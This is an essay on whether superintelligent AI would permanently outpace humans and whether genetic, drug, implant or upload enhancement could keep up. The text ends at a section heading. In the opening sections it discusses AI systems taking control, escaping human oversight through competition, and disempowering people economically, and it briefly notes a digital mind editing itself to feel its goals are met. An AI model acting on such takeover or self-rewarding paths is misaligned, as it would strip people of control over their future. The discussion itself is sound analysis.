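# Whether superintelligent machines would leave humans behind for good, and whether enhanced uploads could keep up

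## What being left behind means, and how a human mind might be changed

Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. If machines reach that level, people might live under them, live apart from them, or try to match them by changing their own minds. Writers have disagreed since the 1950s about which of these is likely and which is desirable, and much of the debate goes back to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good.

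Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good (1962) had made a similar argument in terms of cost. If somebody built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times as much would probably buy one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". Its owners could then educate it, teach it how its own parts fit together, and ask it for a larger and far more economical successor.

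B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good replied that a builder who could reach the human level could probably go far past it at about double the cost.

Part of Good's loop now exists. The evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. No AI yet designs its own successor unaided, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*, and sceptics such as Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), question whether the loop will lead to runaway progress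 at all.

### Four meanings of "left behind"

Good's conclusion is only about intelligence. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes. He admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, and that the human race might become redundant. Alan Turing had gone further in 1951. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and wrote that people should therefore expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

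The argument depends heavily on that "therefore." Being left behind could mean at least four different things: having less ability, losing control over events, having no economic role, or holding a smaller share of the world's resources.

A person can be far less able than a machine and still control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still keep 99.9% of its time for itself. Good also assumed human control when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge did not expect the arrangement to last, because he thought rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able than unrestricted rivals,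 and human competition would favour the rivals. Competition may therefore lead people who are less able than machines to lose control of them as well.

Work is easier to separate from welfare. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which that share gradually falls toward zero while people stay rich, because they own capital or governments pay them an income. Someone who retires at forty on a portfolio of shares is already fine even though the economy does not need her labour.

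Now suppose the income comes from a state that lives on taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented, since it no longer depends on their work. A strike would not reduce its revenue. The citizens might grow richer every year while AI systems decide what the economy builds and for whom. Kulveit and colleagues call the economic version of this loss of control "relative disempowerment", and count it as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls.

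A smaller share of resources can still be a larger amount. If the economy grows a hundredfold and human beings go from owning all of it to owning 5%, they own five times what they did before. But not everything would grow a hundredfold, and AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A shrinking share does little harm only while people can still afford the scarce things they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues use "absolute disempowerment" for the extreme case, in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy.

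To say that any of these would last forever is a further claim, and it needs a separate reason in each case. A gap in ability lasts if the leading minds keep improving faster than the others can. It might close if there is a technological ceiling, a point where the laws of physics allow little further discovery or improvement by any mind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that physical law would stop an intelligence explosion at some point, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

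Humans might not regain control even if they caught up with the machines in ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of control could be effectively irreversible. Past societies, however brutal, relied on human beings, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A state and an economy that ran on AI would not have that weakness. If so, people who one day matched the machines in intelligence might find the land, money and offices already taken.

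### Routes to a more capable human mind

An enhancement is any change that makes a mind more able than it was. The online discussion series *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises five routes to superintelligence from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Emulation, biological cognition and brain-computer interfaces all start from a human brain. A slower variant of emulation turns the brain into a machine piece by piece. AI doesn't have to start from a particular person's mind, and a better organisation leaves each member's mind as it was.

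Drugs and genetic changes both act on the biological brain. A drug alters how the cells of an existing brain signal to each other, usually for as long as the person keeps taking it. A genetic change mostly affects how a brain grows, so it would mainly benefit children not yet born. Anyone hoping to keep level with machines this way would have to wait for those children to grow up.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain, writes signals to it, or does both. The neurons stay where they are, and much of the gain comes from whatever the brain is connected to. Vinge thought such links might become so intimate that users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. He called the wider approach Intelligence Amplification and expected it to be a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved".

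Gradual replacement removes neurons one at a time. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches to a neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and connections. Once the simulation is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps sending the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull, and then moves on to the next neuron. If every replacement works perfectly, the person may not notice anything.

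Scanning followed by emulation handles the whole brain at once. Technicians freeze or chemically fix a brain, cut it into very thin layers, and record where the neurons are and how they connect. Software turns the images into a model, and a computer runs the model. If this works, the result is an upload, an emulation of a particular person's brain. The cutting destroys the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes mapping the connections as inherently destructive work that begins after death. It also calls for recordings of the brain's activity made during life, since a wiring diagram alone does not show how the neurons behave. Chalmers called a scanner that could do the job from outside a living head the "holy grail", but in 2010 he saw no such technology on the horizon.

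Uploading does not by itself make anyone cleverer, since an exact emulation running at the original speed has the same abilities as the person it came from. But engineers could speed up, copy and edit the uploaded mind. Speeding it up may matter least. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever produce a human insight. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more profound, which he found hard to describe.

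Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either by replacing neurons one at a time or by scanning the brain. On that view, drugs, genetic changes and implants might narrow the gap for a while, but they would not be enough for long-run parity, meaning abilities close enough to those of the leading minds to compete with them on equal terms.

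### Emulation and imitation

An upload is an emulation, which is easy to confuse with a simulation but much harder to make. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 definitions, call a model a simulation if it matches its target's outputs, whether or not it reproduces what goes on inside. An emulation has to match the outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

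Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. But it is likely to go wrong in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would access the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

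In practice the memory test would be less clear-cut, because people misremember their childhoods too, and a faithful emulation should repeat the diarist's false memories just as confidently. The difference is where the answer comes from, which an interview transcript does not show.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also need criteria for the inside of a model. They grade models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the network's capacity to change with experience, and they set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation. They measure faithfulness separately, so an emulation can reach the minimum without being faithful. No one yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or the model might have to include individual molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments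 can settle the question.

This distinction affects who gets left behind. If the diary model somehow grew into a superintelligence, a machine with a familiar manner would have surpassed the diarist, who would be no more capable than before. An enhanced upload would be a human-derived mind, meaning one that began as a human or an upload, however much it has since changed. Whether it would be conscious or the same person is a separate question.

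### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers sees four options for people if AI more intelligent than any human exists: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He compares them in terms of self-interest, and extinction needs no discussion.

Isolation means that people have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side or both live in a virtual world. Chalmers likens this to a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere, and expects many people to find it unattractive. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as the lesser party. Chalmers thinks this may be unworkable, because the artificial systems will almost certainly run enormously faster than people do, and that it threatens to "greatly diminish the significance of our lives". He allows that it might appeal more if the machines held human happiness as their greatest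 value, but still thinks it much better to be their peers. The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either through brain enhancement or through emulation followed by enhancement.

This is an argument by elimination, and the step most open to question is the one that eliminates inferiority. The word "inferiority" covers being slower, being poor and having no say, but a difference in speed establishes only the first. The complaint about significance is a judgement about what makes a life worth living, and people who already spend their days among far more gifted people may not share it.

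The four outcomes can also follow one another. Chalmers notes that enhancement might be how superhuman intelligence first arrives, or it might come after AI has become superhuman without it, perhaps because the AI systems' designers made them value human enhancement. In the second case, humanity experiences inferiority before integration, and reaches integration only if the machines, or whoever directs them, allow it.

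There are five main positions on whether humans could keep up with superintelligent machines and whether they would need to. The first is that purpose-built AI, which engineers design or train rather than copy from a particular brain, will get ahead of humans and stay ahead. The second is that people can keep up by improving their living brains. The third is that uploaded humans, once enhanced, will be the minds that take off. The fourth is that humans may fall behind but could catch up later, when the leaders have less left to discover. The fifth is that people could live well alongside far greater minds without matching them.

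## The case that machines pull away

People who expect purpose-built AI to get ahead of humans and stay ahead can point to how much more engineers can do with a mind that runs as software than with a living brain. Their argument doesn't require machines to think in some way a brain never could. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists many advantages of running as software. Most of them apply to uploads too, so whichever kind of digital mind arrives first would be the first to use them.

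### Advantages of running as software

Serial speed is how fast a mind gets through one step after another. A mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year, and Sotala thinks that would be enough to beat any mind with equal skills and resources.

Faster computers could also shorten the time needed to design even faster ones. Chalmers describes computer designers that are themselves programs and need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. Once they move onto the faster machines, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the next takes six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. In practice, building the chips would still take time, however fast the designers think. New computers also gain power mostly by adding parallel processors, which help only with work that can be split up. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up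 from n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the share of the work that can be split. If f is 90%, a thousand processors make the task about ten times faster, and a million do hardly any better. Sotala thinks the spare processors would still be useful, because a mind could follow more trains of thought at once, much as if it had a larger working memory.

Copying may matter more than speed. Raising a worker takes two or three decades, and the first eighteen years cost an American family between $216,000 and $252,000, by an estimate Sotala cites. Copying a digital mind that can already do the job requires only another computer to run it on. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala expects owners to keep making copies as long as each copy earns more than its hardware costs. That would push wages down to the cost of running a computer, and a human worker who needs food and housing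 might not be able to compete.

Copies can also share what they learn. A medical school has to teach every new class the same anatomy, but if a digital mind's skills come in separable parts, one mind could master a subject and pass the skill to all the others. Current AI models already do a version of this, because every running copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Copies with the same goals might also avoid free-riding, which weakens large human groups because members benefit from a common effort whether or not they contribute.

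A digital mind with access to its own code could rewrite its habits of thought directly, which people cannot do. It could try a change on a thousand copies of itself, test them at length, and keep only the version that worked. Sotala suggests that it might remove boredom and fatigue, or build itself a new sense for reading computer code, as the visual cortex evolved for seeing objects. Better algorithms can bring larger gains than faster hardware. On one production-planning benchmark, performance improved about 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms.

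One danger of open access is that a mind could edit itself to feel that it had reached its goals when it hadn't. Reading code is also much easier than understanding it. Sotala concedes that many of these advantages shrink if minds turn out to be hard to modify.

Finally, the skull limits the size of a human brain, while a digital mind can move to a bigger computer. Sotala cites estimates that running an upload in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, and that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter to perform about 10⁴⁰. Even by the higher estimate, that limit is roughly 10¹⁵ times what an upload would need. If hardware improves for years before anyone writes the right software, the first digital mind could start with far more computing power than it needs.

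### Cyborg horses

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research, answer "No." They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with Ford's Model T. They grant that a horse with enough machinery in it could in principle match the fastest racing car. But they argue that nobody would have managed to build one before racing cars existed, or at about the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years, because engineers who start from a horse have to work around its biology.

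If an enhanced person could control ten computers at once by thought, an AI might control a million, ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that research on enhancement could help AI first, because a partial account of how brains store knowledge might give AI researchers ideas long before it led to a working implant.

The analogy assumes that the carmakers carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about "unrestrained AI progress", and if governments stopped AI research, there would be enough time for slow work on enhancement. Both writers favour that work anyway, because they hope smarter people could help find a way out of the danger.

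Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, thought the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AI for no more than "a few weeks or months". He was answering *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post whose writer guessed that people needed about 15 years to develop serious enhancements and had about six years before they lost control of AI. Shulman expected research to keep improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, so any partnership between the two would soon be effectively an AI system. He concluded that enhancement would be useful mainly if it came early, when smarter people could make better decisions about how to build AI safely.

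### How long an enhancement would last

Some simple arithmetic shows how an estimate like Shulman's could come out. Suppose AI has just reached human level and its ability doubles every T years. After t years it stands at 2^(t/T) times the human level. A person who has multiplied her own ability by k, once, is level with it when 2^(t/T) = k, which gives:

t = T × log₂(k)

If T is three months, doubling a person's ability gives three months of parity. A tenfold gain gives about ten months, since log₂(10) is about 3.3. A 10% gain gives less than two weeks.

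People might also keep improving. If their ability doubles every H years, and H is longer than the AI's doubling time T, a k-fold head start lasts log₂(k) ÷ (1/T − 1/H) years. With AI doubling every three months and people's ability every six, a twofold head start lasts six months, compared with three if people don't keep improving. To stay level indefinitely, people's ability would have to double as fast as the AI's.

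The three-month figure comes from a fairly narrow test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research. They keep the problems secret so that future models cannot train on the answers, but they published a sample task that is not in the test. In this task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The aim is for a small language model trained on the selection to predict good text as accurately as possible.

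The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and assigned at least two to each task under the same limits. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

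If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. On this measure machines have already passed the human level, and the best expert would need a 2.3-fold enhancement to match the best model.

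But TasteVal measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments, not general intelligence. The same runs also gave a much slower growth rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and looked only at how good the final results were, scores doubled every 14.6 months. The choice between the two rates makes a large difference to how long an enhancement lasts:

| One-time gain in ability | Parity if AI doubles every 3 months | Parity if AI doubles every 14.6 months |
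|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 days | 2 months |
| 2-fold | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100-fold | 20 months | 8 years |

Neither rate covers choosing which problems to work on, and the tasks came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also had a model label 540 of the AI submissions for originality, and it found no newly invented components. None of the human submissions had one either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

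Machines do less well on other tests of research judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents propose experiments and rank them, and could not show that their top-ranked experiments were better than the ones they had written down first. These results make it hard to say that AI has reached the human level in research as a whole, which is the formula's starting point.

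### Diminishing returns

The formula also assumes that AI goes on doubling. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that it would do so for long. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chipmakers' research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so they kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

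He also doubts that more computing power produces proportionally more intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. Even linear growth would eventually overtake a one-time enhancement. If AI started at human level and added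 one human level of ability every three months, it would match a tenfold enhancement in 27 months.

Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. But even an advance of that size might leave people behind. If AI's intelligence doubled every two years, which Thorstad thinks is too slow for an intelligence explosion, it would still grow enough in under seven years to cancel out the advantage of a tenfold enhancement.

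Each advance in AI makes the next one harder to find, but it also improves the AI that searches for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which effect would be larger by asking how much a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement if the number of researchers and computers stays the same. In ordinary industries the answer is well below 1%. AI adds a second path, because better algorithms make more capable AI, which does better research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two paths add up to more than 1%, but if they add up to less, it slows down unless somebody adds more people or computers.

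Cunningham and colleagues compare this with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

The efficiency gains that Jaffe and Sherburn measured could make up the difference, but only if AI takes over nearly all of the research. They calculate that if AI ran the whole laboratory, progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range at best. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that feedback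 could overcome diminishing returns. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more cautious because its estimates for three areas of AI fall on both sides of the threshold and the data behind them are poor.

People could fall behind even without a self-sustaining intelligence explosion. AI companies can keep progress going by buying more chips and hiring more staff, as long as they have the money. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done each year grows faster still.

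### Other things that could stop the machines

Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are a serious obstacle. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain would level off at about 21%. He doubts that this would happen, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

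Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. One case is weak evidence for a claim about many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems.

Chalmers makes a better argument in a reply to his critics. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if no mind could be much cleverer than a human genius, such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. Speed alone may not produce new kinds of insight, as Vinge's example of a sped-up dog suggests, but these machines would already be as intelligent as human geniuses.

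Chalmers also repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the limited capacity of students' brains would stop it. AI designers may not face that limit, because they can replace the whole system and not just what it has learned.

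AI may also get better at improving AI without getting better at other things. A system might become extraordinary at programming but remain mediocre at settling wars, and Chalmers regards it as an open question how far such abilities go together. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If this gap persists, machines might pull away in some kinds of thinking while people keep up in others.

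If an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, Chalmers thinks the most likely reason is that somebody decides against it. People might refuse to build such machines or ban them, and a machine might decline to build a successor that could replace it. A war or an energy shortage could also prevent an explosion. Chalmers is not sure that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed one with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not stop the work, for fear that a foreign power would build the machines first.

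Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but society to change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. These delays are a good reason to expect people to keep their jobs and influence for longer than a comparison of abilities would suggest. They do much less to close the gap in ability, since an AI can be far better than any chemist while its drugs wait for approval.

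Slow institutions would probably hold back enhancement even more. Anything that changes a patient's brain has to go through trials, while an AI company can replace one model with a better one overnight. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* guessed that even a method that worked in chimpanzees would need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and testing before people could use it. At the slower of the two TasteVal rates, AI would double about twelve times in that period.

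So if AI reaches human level across the board and keeps improving at roughly these rates for even a few years, it will open a gap that a one-time enhancement cannot close. That gap may not last. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy gives us reason to expect that even the best minds will one day run short of new ideas, and the formula doesn't cover what happens after that.

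## The case for keeping level by improving living brains

Few people expect an unaided brain to keep level with machines. Most plans join the brain to a computer, so that better computers also make the person more able. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge started with the computers people already had in 1993. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he wanted researchers to improve the pair as a single system. His suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, building programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving advice, and, near the end of his list, putting electrodes in the brain.

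In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s tiny devices will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers in the cloud. He thinks people will have made themselves a million times more intelligent by 2045.

People in Silicon Valley call this joining of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge", according to Vance in *The Merge*. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly to bring it about, because he thinks AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it. How the merger would work is much less clear, as Erler and Müller point out in *AI as IA* (2025). Musk thinks there is little time to work it out. In July 2026 he expected AI to pass human intelligence within five years, as Ingham reported in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026).

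In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted to start with brain-computer interfaces, then improve the brain biologically, and perhaps finally upload people fully. He expected somebody to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government could police every small group that has a computer, and he thought no team of humans using tools by hand could compete with such an AI.

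*We have to Upgrade*, the forum post that compared 15 years for an upgrade with six years of remaining human control, also argues that humans need to become much wiser as well as more intelligent. Even if AI did exactly what its owners told it, some of those owners would be awful people with far more power than before. Some commenters thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One had started a neuroscience PhD hoping that substantial enhancement was 15 to 30 years away, but a few years later estimated 50 to 75 years, largely because academic medicine puts so many obstacles in the way of research that aims to raise people above normal health.

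### Choosing and editing genes

Carl Shulman explained in his comment on the same post why adult brains are hard to improve. Much of the difference in ability between people comes from how their brains develop early in life, and that development is over by adulthood. Changing an embryo's genes, or choosing between embryos, would act before it starts.

Embryo selection needs no new surgery. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. Software then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is:

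gain = σ × E(n)

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the embryos' predicted scores, in IQ points, and E(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos typically lies above the average. Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), took σ to be 7.5 points, which assumes a very good genetic predictor. For ten embryos E(n) is about 1.54, so the gain is about 11.5 points, which would move an average child to about the 78th percentile. The gain is about 19 points with a hundred embryos and about 24 with a thousand, so extra embryos soon add little.

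Real predictors are much worse. Karavani and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the predictors of the time, enough to move an average child to the 57th percentile. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective clients to expect more than six. Nobody will know for many years whether the children score as well as predicted.

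Editing could in principle go further, because it isn't limited to the variants that the parents carry. But each variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, so an editor would have to change hundreds of them to produce a large gain. Researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, and every extra edit adds to the risk of damaging the embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, had tried to alter only one gene, to protect the children from HIV.

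One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggested editing adults to need less sleep, which seemed easier than editing them for intelligence. Someone who slept four hours a night instead of eight would have 25% more waking time. That would be useful, but AI that doubled in ability every three months would cancel out the gain in about a month.

Time is the larger problem with genetic methods. A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 will turn twenty in 2047. Even at the slower of the two TasteVal rates, AI would double about seventeen times before then, though neither rate is guaranteed to last that long.

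The child would also be stuck with the technology of 2026. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, compares this to owning a phone that you can never replace. Parents choose an embryo once, and later advances in embryo selection can't help the person it becomes. If the methods improved as fast as consumer electronics, each group of enhanced children would soon face younger rivals with much better enhancements. Sparrow thinks people might then have only two or three years at the top, in their early twenties, and might rationally prefer to ban some enhancements.

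He admits that this wouldn't matter so much if progress took decades, since older generations already give way to younger ones. Embryo selection has so far progressed that slowly. But AI already improves as fast as Sparrow's phones, so machines could overtake enhanced children even if younger enhanced children don't.

### Drugs and stimulation

Drugs work on adults, and within hours. Stimulants such as methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) mainly raise dopamine and noradrenaline, two of the brain's signalling chemicals. They can help people concentrate, but the effect on healthy people is small. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) pooled controlled trials of three drugs. Methylphenidate improved test scores by 0.21 standard deviations, or about three points on a scale like that of IQ. Modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy,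 improved them by 0.12 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no clear effect.

Drugs can make people try harder without helping them think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers the same three drugs or a placebo and set them a difficult puzzle in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit under a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well. Some who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on a drug.

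Electrical stimulation has a similarly mixed record. Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of healthy adults in 2015 and found no reliable benefit to thinking from a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. Repeated sessions may do more. Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that four days of rhythmic stimulation improved the memory of people over 65 for at least a month. But those people's memory was in decline, so the result doesn't show that stimulation would help a healthy thirty-year-old.

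Drugs and brain stimulation improve adults' cognition about as much as the weaker forms of embryo selection might improve children's. Neither approach comes close to a twofold gain, and nobody has found a way to keep increasing the gains year after year.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Implants have made the clearest progress. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of Casey Harrell's brain that controls the muscles of speech. Harrell, an American climate campaigner, could no longer speak clearly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. When he tries to talk, software identifies the sounds he is attempting, assembles them into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and reads them out in a copy of his old voice.

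*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell produced about 56 words a minute and nearly two million words in all. The 99% accuracy was measured in controlled tests. At home, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and rated 79% of over 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct (NIH, *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, 2026). His caregivers learned to set it up without the researchers' help, which may matter more to other patients than a few extra words a minute.

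Typing works in much the same way, except that the person tries to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* reports a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute in a trial with two paralysed people. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares this with 90 characters a minute for an implant that decoded imagined handwriting several years earlier. In Shanghai, a woman with ALS received one implant for the sounds of Mandarin and another for its tones. After over a month of practice, she could produce about 80 Chinese characters a minute by trying to speak, with over 95% accuracy, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). Her speed reached 110 characters a minute when she mouthed the words silently, though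 with more errors.

Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot sews into the brain. In January 2026 the company had 21 participants. Some controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits a second, compared with 8 to 10 for an ordinary person using a mouse, according to figures relayed in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. By November Neuralink had implanted more than 30 people and had permission for a pivotal trial, whose results a company uses to seek approval to sell a device. The device is still experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

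The best of three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Going from 3.7 to 10 in about nine years means doubling roughly every six years. The two groups used different tests, so this rate is only a rough guide, but it's much slower than doubling every three months. These figures also measure how fast someone can move a cursor, which is a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

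Healthy people are unlikely to have brain surgery just to control a cursor slightly faster. A device outside the skull would be easier to accept, but it picks up a much weaker signal. In *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised, then used software to reconstruct the text they had already typed. The software got 29% of the characters wrong with a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 65% wrong with scalp electrodes, which are far cheaper and easier to wear.

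These devices restore lost abilities and, except for cursor control, are still slower than the ordinary way of doing the same thing. Nobody has yet used one to make a healthy person reason better. Supporters hope for a connection to an AI so fast that the AI becomes part of the person's own thinking.

### The bandwidth dispute

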